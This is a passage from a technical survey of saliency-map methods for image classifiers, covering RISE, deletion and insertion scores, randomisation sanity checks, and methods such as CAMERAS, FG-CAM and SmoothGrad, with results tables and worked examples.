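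The figure depends on what counts as close enough. Brunke and colleagues set the limit at the most common distance in their sample, after checking by eye that it gave good results. More pictures would have met a looser limit. Still, many maps had not stabilized even with four times as many masks as Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same type of network.

One of the pictures whose maps did not converge showed several goldfish. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at least one fish was nearly always visible with half the picture hidden, so nearly every masked copy got a high score. This resembles the case of the flat map above. The maps did converge when the masks kept only a tenth of the picture, but only as the number of masks approached 32,768.

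They also varied the grid from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 cells on two photographs of dogs. Finer grids gave more distinct peaks, centred on the individual dogs. With finer grids, runs disagreed more for one photograph and less for the other, so a finer grid isn't always noisier in practice. Brunke and colleagues found no rule for choosing the settings in advance. *FreqRISE* (2024), which adapts the method to sound recordings, also reports that there is no principled way to choose them.

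Noise seems to affect the background of a map more than its main peaks. In *FreqRISE*, ruling out the irrelevant parts of a recording took about 10,000 masks, while finding the relevant parts took fewer. Petsiuk and colleagues also show failures where RISE picked out important features but left noise around them. If this holds generally, a user who looks only at the brightest patch needs fewer masks than one who wants to know which parts of the picture the model ignored.

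With very few masks, even the peaks are unreliable. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied RISE to weather-forecasting models and compared maps from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between them was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024, although the test covered only nine cases.

Better sampling can reduce the number of model runs. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, replace the random draws with a sequence that covers the possible masks more evenly, and let each cell dim by any amount. A region's score is then the share of the variation in the class score that comes from dimming that region, alone or in combination with others. They report matching or beating existing methods with at most half as many model runs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a competitive result for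 the same method with 492 runs, about a sixteenth of what RISE used.

A RISE map can also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels, however many masks are used. RISE normally fills them with a constant colour. When Brunke and colleagues tried different fills, including black, white and a blurred copy of the photograph, some maps changed considerably even though they had converged. For one picture of a bird, one fill produced a map that highlighted the left wing, and another produced a map that highlighted the feet. Brunke and colleagues conclude that current masking methods should not be used in practice. That seems too sweeping for tasks that need only a rough location, but their results are a good reason not to trust the finer details of a single RISE map.

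### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two scores for comparing saliency maps, which many later papers use:

- **Deletion** removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better.
- **Insertion** starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better.

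Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full image and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each successive quarter of the pixels is removed. The area under the straight lines joining these points is about 0.21. A worse map might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and an area of about 0.54.

Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image. On a plain background, a restored oval patch might look like a balloon to the classifier, and blur makes such mistakes less likely. For deletion, they fill the removed pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

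They compared RISE on ImageNet with Grad-CAM, LIME (which scores irregular segments of the image) and a sliding window that hides one 64-pixel square at a time:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
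| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first in every column, though some margins were small. It also used 4,000 or 8,000 model runs per image, compared with 1,000 for LIME.

The pointing game, an older test, uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel. The map gets a hit if that pixel lies inside a box a person drew around the object, and accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. On PASCAL VOC 2007 with VGG-16, RISE reached 87.3 per cent, against 80.0 for the best other method. With ResNet-50 it reached 88.9 per cent, behind the original class activation map at 90.6. The class activation map also beat RISE on MSCOCO, a harder collection of photographs, by 58.4 to 55.6 per cent.

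### What these scores reward

The pointing game measures a small part of plausibility because it scores only the map's peak. A blurred patch and a fine outline with the same peak therefore get the same score. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the game also penalises a map that correctly shows a classifier using the road to recognise cars.

Deletion and insertion are meant to measure faithfulness. Both depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so making a map look more focused by squaring its scores does not change either result. The spatial pattern of the ranking does matter. *Poly-CAM* (2022) warns that both procedures tend to create images unlike natural ones. With a speckled map, deletion would remove pixels all over the picture, which could confuse the network even if none of them mattered much. Insertion with a smooth map restores whole patches, which are easier to recognise than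 scattered dots. Deletion may therefore make fine, noisy maps look more faithful than they are, and insertion may do the same for smooth maps.

The scores can also favour methods that remove pixels the same way the test does. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed this in *Explaining by Removing* by comparing two sets of maps for 100 handwritten digits. The sets differed only in how pixels were removed to make them. One method blacked pixels out, and the other used a second network trained to imitate the original when pixels were missing. Their version of deletion measured the rise in the network's error, so higher scores were better. When the test blacked pixels out, the blacking-out maps scored 10.3 and the second-network maps scored 4.4. When the test used the second network, the scores were 0.5 and 3.2 respectively.

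RISE and the deletion score both replace pixels with a constant value, which may explain part of RISE's lead. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which presents another masking method, gives a similar reason for expecting that method to do well on insertion. But a matching fill doesn't guarantee a win. Brunke and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a flamingo, RISE beat Grad-CAM when deletion used blur and lost when it used the same constant fill as RISE.

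None of the three scores measures usefulness, because they don't involve anyone using the map for a task. Petsiuk and colleagues, like Jacovi and Goldberg, want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. *Poly-CAM* instead calls visual assessment the gold standard for comparing maps, but visual assessment without a task mostly measures plausibility.

### RISE as a control in factory inspection

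In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used RISE to check maps that depend on a network's internal design. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers from 64 by 64 pixel images that show which chips passed or failed. They used Grad-CAM for three of the networks. For the fourth, a small vision transformer called ViT-Tiny, they used attention rollout, which combines, across all layers, the weights that control how information moves between image patches. They then applied RISE to all four networks, with 4,000 masks and an 8 by 8 grid.

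They repeated the comparison on MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs in which people marked the defects pixel by pixel. The networks only had to tell defective products from good ones. "Overlap" in the table is the area shared by the map's highlighted region and the marked defect, divided by the total area the two cover.

| Network | Wafers, deletion: own method / RISE | Products, deletion: own method / RISE | Products, overlap: own method / RISE |
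|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 / 0.091 | 0.413 / 0.886 | 0.133 / 0.165 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 / 0.130 | 0.671 / 0.938 | 0.141 / 0.206 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 / 0.096 | 0.509 / 0.709 | 0.102 / 0.162 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 / 0.093 | 0.770 / 0.656 | 0.244 / 0.116 |

On the wafers, RISE did far better than every network's own method. Deleting pixels in random order gave 0.498 for the ResNet and 0.508 for the DenseNet, so Grad-CAM's smooth, plausible patches were about as informative for those networks as no map at all. RISE's low scores show that a different ranking of pixels could do much better on the same networks, so the poor results were due to Grad-CAM.

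The test filled deleted pixels with zeros, as RISE does. When Jia and colleagues used blur instead to test the networks' own maps, ViT-Tiny went from the best score, 0.221, to 0.693, and the ResNet had the best score, 0.559. They did not include RISE in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of RISE's lead depends on filling deleted pixels with zeros.

On the product photographs, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks tested with both, but better than attention rollout on ViT-Tiny. Jia and colleagues suggest that the networks' earlier training on ImageNet may have contributed to these results. The masks could also have contributed, since a dark patch on a product may look like a defect. The probability of "defective" would then stay high whatever RISE hid, as it did with the goldfish. This part of the study used only one training run per network.

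For all four networks, the map with the better deletion score overlapped less with the marked defect, so an engineer would choose a different map depending on which measure they used.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether RISE had done badly on the products because its masks were too coarse. They tried grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells, with cells 16 and 8 pixels across instead of 32. The deletion score for ViT-Tiny got worse, from 0.656 to 0.989 with the 16 by 16 grid and 0.914 with the 32 by 32 grid. Only the ResNet improved noticeably, from 0.886 to 0.839 with the finest grid. They tested the finer grids on 50 images and the original on 200. Jia and colleagues conclude that the coarse grid does not explain the poor results, but they did not test whether more masks would help. The finest grid has 1,024 cells instead of 64, so extra noise could have hidden any gain in detail.

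## Randomisation tests: detailed maps that may ignore what the model learned

Researchers calculate deletion and insertion scores by changing the picture while keeping the network the same. In a randomisation test, they keep the picture, replace what the network has learned with random numbers, and make the map again. If the new map looks like the original, the original carries little information about what the network learned, however sharp it is.

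Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced these tests and explained the idea with a function of two inputs:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a gradient map shows the weights. If training produced the weights 3 and 0.1, the map is (3, 0.1), and the first input matters far more than the second. If random weights of −0.5 and 2 replace them, the map changes to (−0.5, 2), which is right for the new function. A method that just returned the inputs, $(x_1, x_2)$, would give the same map both times. For a photograph, that map would be the photograph itself, so it would look sharp and sensible but reveal nothing about the function.

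Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks in three ways:

- In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights of the layer nearest the class scores, then those of the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained.
- In independent randomisation, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time and left all the others as trained.
- In label randomisation, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same design on them.

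The weight tests used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights were randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test used only the smaller networks. Each network learned more than 95 per cent of its shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them, and did no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency map of a CT scan stayed the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

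### Measuring whether two maps are alike

The most common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ pixels by their scores in each map, and let $d_i$ be the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

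The result of a randomisation test can depend on whether researchers keep the plus and minus signs of the saliency scores. Suppose a map has the scores 4, −3, 2 and −1, and after randomisation the scores are 4, 3, −2 and −1. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.2. But if software displays absolute values, as it often does, both maps show 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the correlation is 1.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the maps one small window at a time. For windows $A$ and $B$ at the same position in the two maps, it equals

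$$\frac{C_1+2m_Am_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2+2v_{AB}}{C_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average scores in the two windows, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances, and $v_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is positive if high scores fall in the same places. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the denominators away from zero. The left-hand fraction is near 1 if the windows are about equally bright, and the right-hand fraction is near 1 if they contain the same pattern. The SSIM of the whole map is the average over all windows, which were 5 pixels wide in this study. Adebayo and colleagues also measured HOG similarity, which is the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps.

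### Which methods passed

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed substantially | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Signs changed, but the object's outline stayed visible | Mixed |

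Grad-CAM therefore passed the test on its own but failed once it was multiplied by guided backpropagation to add pixel detail. This is a little surprising, since the Grad-CAM part of the product did change under randomisation. Perhaps the lines from guided backpropagation remained recognisable even though Grad-CAM's soft patch had changed.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input (each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value) depend on how the maps are compared. In the Inception network, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the shape of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks. Someone looking at the usual heatmap could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of the trained network.

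The label test gave similar results. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) interprets the original results as showing that only two methods fully passed, and notes that some measures distinguished between maps that looked nearly the same.

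Adebayo and colleagues also took a network trained to estimate children's age from skeletal X-rays and compared its guided backpropagation map with one from a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist could not tell from the detailed map alone whether it came from a working model.

### How an untrained network can produce a sharp outline

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes abruptly. It involves no classifier and usually no training. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. The edges in a picture of a bird include the beak and wings, which a viewer would expect a classifier to use, so the viewer is likely to take the edges as confirmation that it does.

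A network with random weights can act as an edge detector too. Take a row of eight pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. Each unit of a one-layer network covers three neighbouring pixels, multiplies them by −3, 1 and 1, adds up the results and applies ReLU. The network's output is the sum over all units. Where the three pixels have the same brightness, the total is negative and the unit is off. Only the two units that straddle the step are on, with values of 3 and 7. The gradient of the output for the eight pixels is therefore

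$$(0,\ 0,\ -3,\ -2,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0).$$

The map marks the edge even though the weights are untrained. If the weights were in reverse order, the units would respond to a drop in brightness instead, so a layer with many random filters can detect many kinds of edge.

Adebayo and colleagues analysed a two-dimensional version of this network and suggested that deeper networks might behave similarly. In a deep network with random weights, the plain gradient becomes noisy, but guided backpropagation can preserve the contours because it blocks the negative signals that would otherwise cancel them.

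In integrated gradients, the outline has another source, the multiplication by the difference between the photograph and the baseline image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by leaving out the multiplication. They randomised an Inception network from the top down, with ten random draws at each step. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half what it was with the multiplication.

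Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. The maps gave a score to each piece of a word, and both versions of integrated gradients produced maps that became dissimilar to the originals after randomisation. Their explanation is that BERT represents each piece of text by a long list of numbers, which don't form a visible pattern as pixels do. Adding up the scores over the list also lets positive and negative values cancel. So the same method can look insensitive to training when applied to photographs but sensitive when applied to text. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, an easy way to check how much of a map's detail comes only from the photograph.

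### Pictures with only one thing in them

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images used in the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, while a trained one should respond to it because it determines the answer. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the centre.

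They designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST images, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the pair, here the espresso, came from the five classes that determined the label. The network reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

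Guided backpropagation maps from trained networks differed clearly from those of untrained networks in every task. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from an untrained network and from a network trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients also did well, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

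This disproves the strong claim that guided backpropagation maps are independent of the model. But Yona and Greenfeld show example maps rather than scores, and in the tasks with two objects, a map only has to highlight the right object, which a coarse map could do. The experiments don't test whether the fine lines within the espresso picture, which give the method most of its visual appeal, correspond to anything the network used. With an ordinary photograph of a single object, a user still can't tell how much of the outline comes from training.

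### Why noisy maps do well and smooth maps can look unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that SSIM rewards noise. If two windows contain unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, and the right-hand fraction in the formula shrinks to

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

With $C_2$ = 0.001 and a variance of 0.05 in each window, this is about 0.01. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success may have nothing to do with the learned weights. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with pure random noise, all their similarity measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

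For smooth maps, the constant $C_2$ instead raises the SSIM score. Two unrelated windows of similar brightness still score about 0.83 if the variance in each is only 0.0001. A window 5 pixels wide covers only a small part of one enlarged Grad-CAM cell, so the map's values inside it are nearly constant. This may be why Grad-CAM was near the top of Adebayo and colleagues' SSIM curves, close to guided backpropagation, even though they judged that it passed the test.

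Other measures are also unreliable for smooth maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) used cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps whose scores are proportional. After full randomisation, RISE maps had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the originals, although their rankings had deteriorated. RISE gives even irrelevant pixels a substantial score, and this shared background dominates the calculation. For example, if a map has the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and the highest score moves to another corner, the cosine similarity with the original is still 0.86. For the map built into the *qZACH-ViT* network, the cosine similarity was 0.963, but the top tenth of locations overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

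A comparison between a blurred map and a detailed one can therefore reflect their texture as much as their dependence on the model. Rank correlation is less sensitive to smoothness than SSIM, but noise lowers both.

### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely in cascading randomisation, because much of the network stays intact until the late steps. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, no set of weights above them can make the grass affect the output. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues consider two equally large groups of units with random weights, one group at least ten times as active as the other. They prove that when the more active group's total contribution is positive, the less active group's contribution exceeds it in at most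 about 3 per cent of draws.

Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add that input to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The map also changed little, as a faithful map should when the network still behaves much as it did before.

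They also compared the randomisation results with a deletion-style test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred versions and tracked the class probability. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomisation test. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method Bach and colleagues used to compare coarse and fine maps, also did substantially better than those three methods.

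This is evidence that guided backpropagation carries some information about the model, but blurring the images may have favoured it. Blurring removes edges and hardly changes flat areas, so a map that traces edges would tend to select the regions that blurring changes most, even if an edge detector produced it. Running the same test on an edge detector's output would show how large this effect is.

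Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomisation only to check whether the weights affect a map at all, not to rank methods that pass. They suggest that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strongly active features first.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the weight test to three of them, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a SmoothGrad version of each. They judged the maps for 15 images by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomised network's map looked like the output of an edge detector. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights:

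| Detector | Guided backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the high score for guided backpropagation on that detector is a score for plain gradients.

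On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern after randomisation, which shifted across the image but was regular enough to keep SSIM high. The paper is also inconsistent about which maps pass. According to its results section, every method passes the weight test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass both tests. In the label test, which used an SSD detector for marine debris, all the methods gave different maps after the detector was trained on random labels, although for some objects only the texture and strength of the scores differed.

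### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions. One randomises from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy maps. SSIM then rose strongly for gradient-based methods and barely changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the gap, at least by this measure.

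The other revision avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$ from the share $p_b$ in each bin, and measures the relative rise after full randomisation:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{randomised}) - \xi(\text{original})}{\xi(\text{original})}.$$

The idea is that a random network should produce a more disordered map. But the entropy, like the Gini index, ignores position. A map with the scores 0, 0, 0 and 1 has an entropy of about 0.56 wherever the 1 is, so the entropy would not change if randomisation moved the highlight to the opposite corner.

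Researchers in 2026 still use the original cascading test, often with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among others, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for the SplitLRP method after randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) repeats the randomisation with five seeds on a weather model, and also compares each map with the input data to check directly whether the map merely copies it. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both did well there, although their results on photographs were mixed.

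*FedXCrop* (2026) compares a coarse method with a pixel-level one on a crop disease classifier. It gives these average rank correlations with the original maps for 40 images:

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Down to block 14 | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Down to block 10 | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Down to block 6 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
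| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

*FedXCrop* calls this a partial failure for SmoothGrad and attributes much of its map to low-level image structure. The early rows support this, since the map hardly depended on the layers that turn features into a diagnosis. But the correlation fell to about 0.3 when randomisation reached block 14, so the map depended on learned weights further down the network. With the whole network randomised, the two methods' correlations were fairly close.

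### What a pass is worth

Passing a randomisation test shows that the learned weights affect the map, but not that they affect it in the right way. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the output as a heatmap. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass every weight and label randomisation test, even though none of its maps would be faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that a method can pass both and still be uninformative for later tasks.

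A failure is more informative if the randomisation changed what the network does and the correct map should have changed visibly. The X-ray example nearly meets both conditions, because all the weights were random. A map that looked the same without any learning could hardly have helped someone find out what that network had learned.

The tests involve no users, so they cannot measure usefulness directly. A map that fails could still help someone classify an image, for instance by making a faint contour in a scan easier to see, but an edge detector might help just as much. A user study could check this by showing one group maps from the trained network and another group maps from a copy with random weights. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would not have come from anything the network had learned.

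## Changing sharpness on purpose: finer activation maps and smoothed gradients

Some researchers have tried to make class activation maps finer, and others to make gradient maps smoother. This work is better evidence about sharpness than a comparison of Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, because it changes how much detail a single method shows. But each technique also changes something else, and few of the researchers tested the resulting maps on people.

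### CAMERAS: the same photograph at several sizes

In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues trace Grad-CAM's blur to two steps. Grad-CAM replaces all the gradients for a feature map with their average and fills in most of the final map by interpolation. When a ResNet reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to a 7 by 7 grid, interpolation supplies 99.9 per cent of the values in the displayed map.

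CAMERAS still uses only the last convolutional layer, but runs the network several times:

1. Enlarge the photograph in steps, up to about 1,000 pixels on each side.
2. Run the network on each version, and keep the version only if the predicted class stays the same.
3. Stretch the feature maps and their gradients from each version to 224 by 224.
4. Average the feature maps over all the versions, and do the same with the gradients.
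5. Multiply each averaged feature map $\bar A_k$ by its averaged gradients $\bar W_k$, pixel by pixel, and add up the products.

The map is the positive part of this sum, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\Psi = \mathrm{rescale}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar W_k\odot \bar A_k\Big)\Big).$$

The network shrinks every input by the same factor, so a photograph enlarged to 1,000 pixels wide gives a grid of about 31 by 31 cells. Each cell then corresponds to about 7 pixels of the original photograph's width instead of 32. The true resolution is somewhat coarser because CAMERAS also averages in the grids from smaller versions.

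Keeping a separate gradient for each location can also sharpen the map. In the earlier 2 by 2 Grad-CAM example, the averaged weights gave 2 and 1 in the top row. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient gives 3.2 and 1.2 instead, and the bottom row is zero either way. After rescaling so that the largest score is 1, the top-right cell has a score of about 0.38 instead of 0.5, so more of the total is in the top-left cell. To reduce noise, CAMERAS averages the gradients over image sizes instead of over the whole map.

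Jalwana and colleagues argue that using larger versions of the image can only improve the map, because stretching a fine grid introduces less error than stretching a coarse one. This assumes that the fine grid is a better sample of the same underlying map. But a dog in an enlarged image may be bigger than most dogs in the training pictures, and the network may recognise it by different features. Checking that the predicted class stays the same doesn't rule this out.

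They compared CAMERAS with other methods in the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. These are the percentages of hits:

| Method | PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | MSCOCO, ResNet-50 | MSCOCO, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 86.6 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| RISE | 86.4 | 86.9 | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| CAMERAS | 94.2 | 86.2 | 69.9 | 55.4 |

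The improvement is large on ResNet-50 but small or absent on VGG-16. Jalwana and colleagues attribute this difference to ResNet-50 being the better classifier. VGG-16 also starts with a finer grid, 14 by 14, so it may have had less to gain. A finer grid can plausibly help put the peak on a small object, but the pointing game doesn't measure the rest of the map.

Jalwana and colleagues proposed a measure called positive map density. They multiply the photograph by the map, run the network on the result, and divide the class probability by the map's average score. With ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM 2.33. But the measure mixes faithfulness with concentration. A map with an average score of 0.25 that leaves a class probability of 0.8 gets 3.2, while a map that leaves the same probability with an average score of 0.5 gets 1.6. CAMERAS could therefore score higher partly because its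 highlights cover less of the picture.

Two other results suggest that the maps depend on the network. In a cascading randomisation test on ResNet, the map changed as soon as the researchers randomised the layer nearest the class scores. They also used the maps to guide an adversarial attack, which alters an image to make the network give a wrong answer. When they penalised changes outside the highlighted regions, the attack on ResNet-50 needed changes 56.5 per cent smaller on average than an unguided attack. This is good evidence that the highlighted pixels affect the output, but a coarse Grad-CAM map might have helped just as much.

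The paper contains no experiment with users. Its examples include a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" in which the map highlights a spoon, and maps that highlight individual knots in a chain-link fence. A developer might well want to see such details, but it is still unknown whether they would notice them more often with CAMERAS than with Grad-CAM.

### FG-CAM: adding detail layer by layer

Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) keep the photograph at its normal size in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*. Their method, FG-CAM, multiplies each of the last feature maps by its Grad-CAM weight. It then passes the resulting scores back to earlier layers, which have finer grids, and adds them up only when it reaches the resolution the user wants.

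To pass a score back, FG-CAM divides it among the units that contributed to it. If unit $j$ has importance $I_j$, an earlier unit $i$ with activation $x_i$ and connecting weight $w_{ij}$ receives

$$I_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{w^+_{ij}x_i}{\sum_{i'}w^+_{i'j}x_{i'}}\,I_j,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has importance 6 and receives input from three units with activations 2, 1 and 3, through weights of 1, 2 and −1. The products are 2, 2 and 0, so the three units receive 3, 3 and 0. The same rule appears in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

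The class affects only the scores at the start. After that, the proportions in the formula depend on the photograph and the network's weights. If "dog" and "wolf" both draw on the same cell of the same feature map, FG-CAM will give that cell the same fine pattern for both. Some of the detail may therefore show which parts of the picture activated a feature, but not which parts distinguished the two classes. A randomisation test might show how much this matters, but Qiu and colleagues did not run one.

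They tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Layer-CAM, another variant of Grad-CAM, gives every cell its own weight.

| Grid | Grad-CAM at that layer | Layer-CAM | FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 0.285 | 0.466 | 0.506 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.109 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| 56 × 56 | 0.064 | 0.429 | 0.494 |
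| 224 × 224 | not tested | not tested | 0.521 |

FG-CAM clearly outperforms Grad-CAM here, but Grad-CAM is known to work badly at early layers. The paper gives no figures comparing FG-CAM with an ordinary Grad-CAM map from the last layer, which is the comparison that matters most for a user.

In the right-hand column, which is more informative, faithfulness hardly changes between the 14 by 14 grid and the 56 by 56 grid, which has sixteen times as many cells. The score is slightly higher at full resolution, but Qiu and colleagues also changed the ranking there by including negative scores. LRP scored 0.454 at the same resolution. So FG-CAM seems able to add detail without making the map less faithful, but the detail brings little improvement.

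A second test supports this. Qiu and colleagues kept the half of the pixels that ranked highest in the map and blurred the rest. The class probability fell by an average of 18.7 per cent with the 14 by 14 map, 19.7 per cent with the 56 by 56 map and 16.8 per cent with the full-resolution map.

They also offer a version that removes noise from the scores before passing them back. At full resolution, this made the map much more plausible, raising the share of the total score inside the object's box from 49.5 to 65.5 per cent. The map became slightly less faithful as measured by the difference between insertion and deletion, which fell from 0.521 to 0.501. Qiu and colleagues did not test either version on people.

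### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

Gradient maps have the opposite problem: they give every pixel its own score but look like scattered dots. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that rapid changes in the gradient caused the dots. They moved a photograph a tiny distance towards a noisy copy that looked the same to the human eye. The network's prediction stayed correct throughout, but the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

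SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the photograph, each with different random noise:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_c\big(x+\varepsilon_i\big),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues liked the results best when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change when they used more than 50 copies.

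SmoothGrad averages each pixel's score across copies of the photograph, whereas blurring would average it with the scores of neighbouring pixels. Two neighbouring pixels can therefore still get very different scores, so the resolution stays at one pixel. This may explain why Smilkov and colleagues describe smoothing the gradients as a way to sharpen the map.

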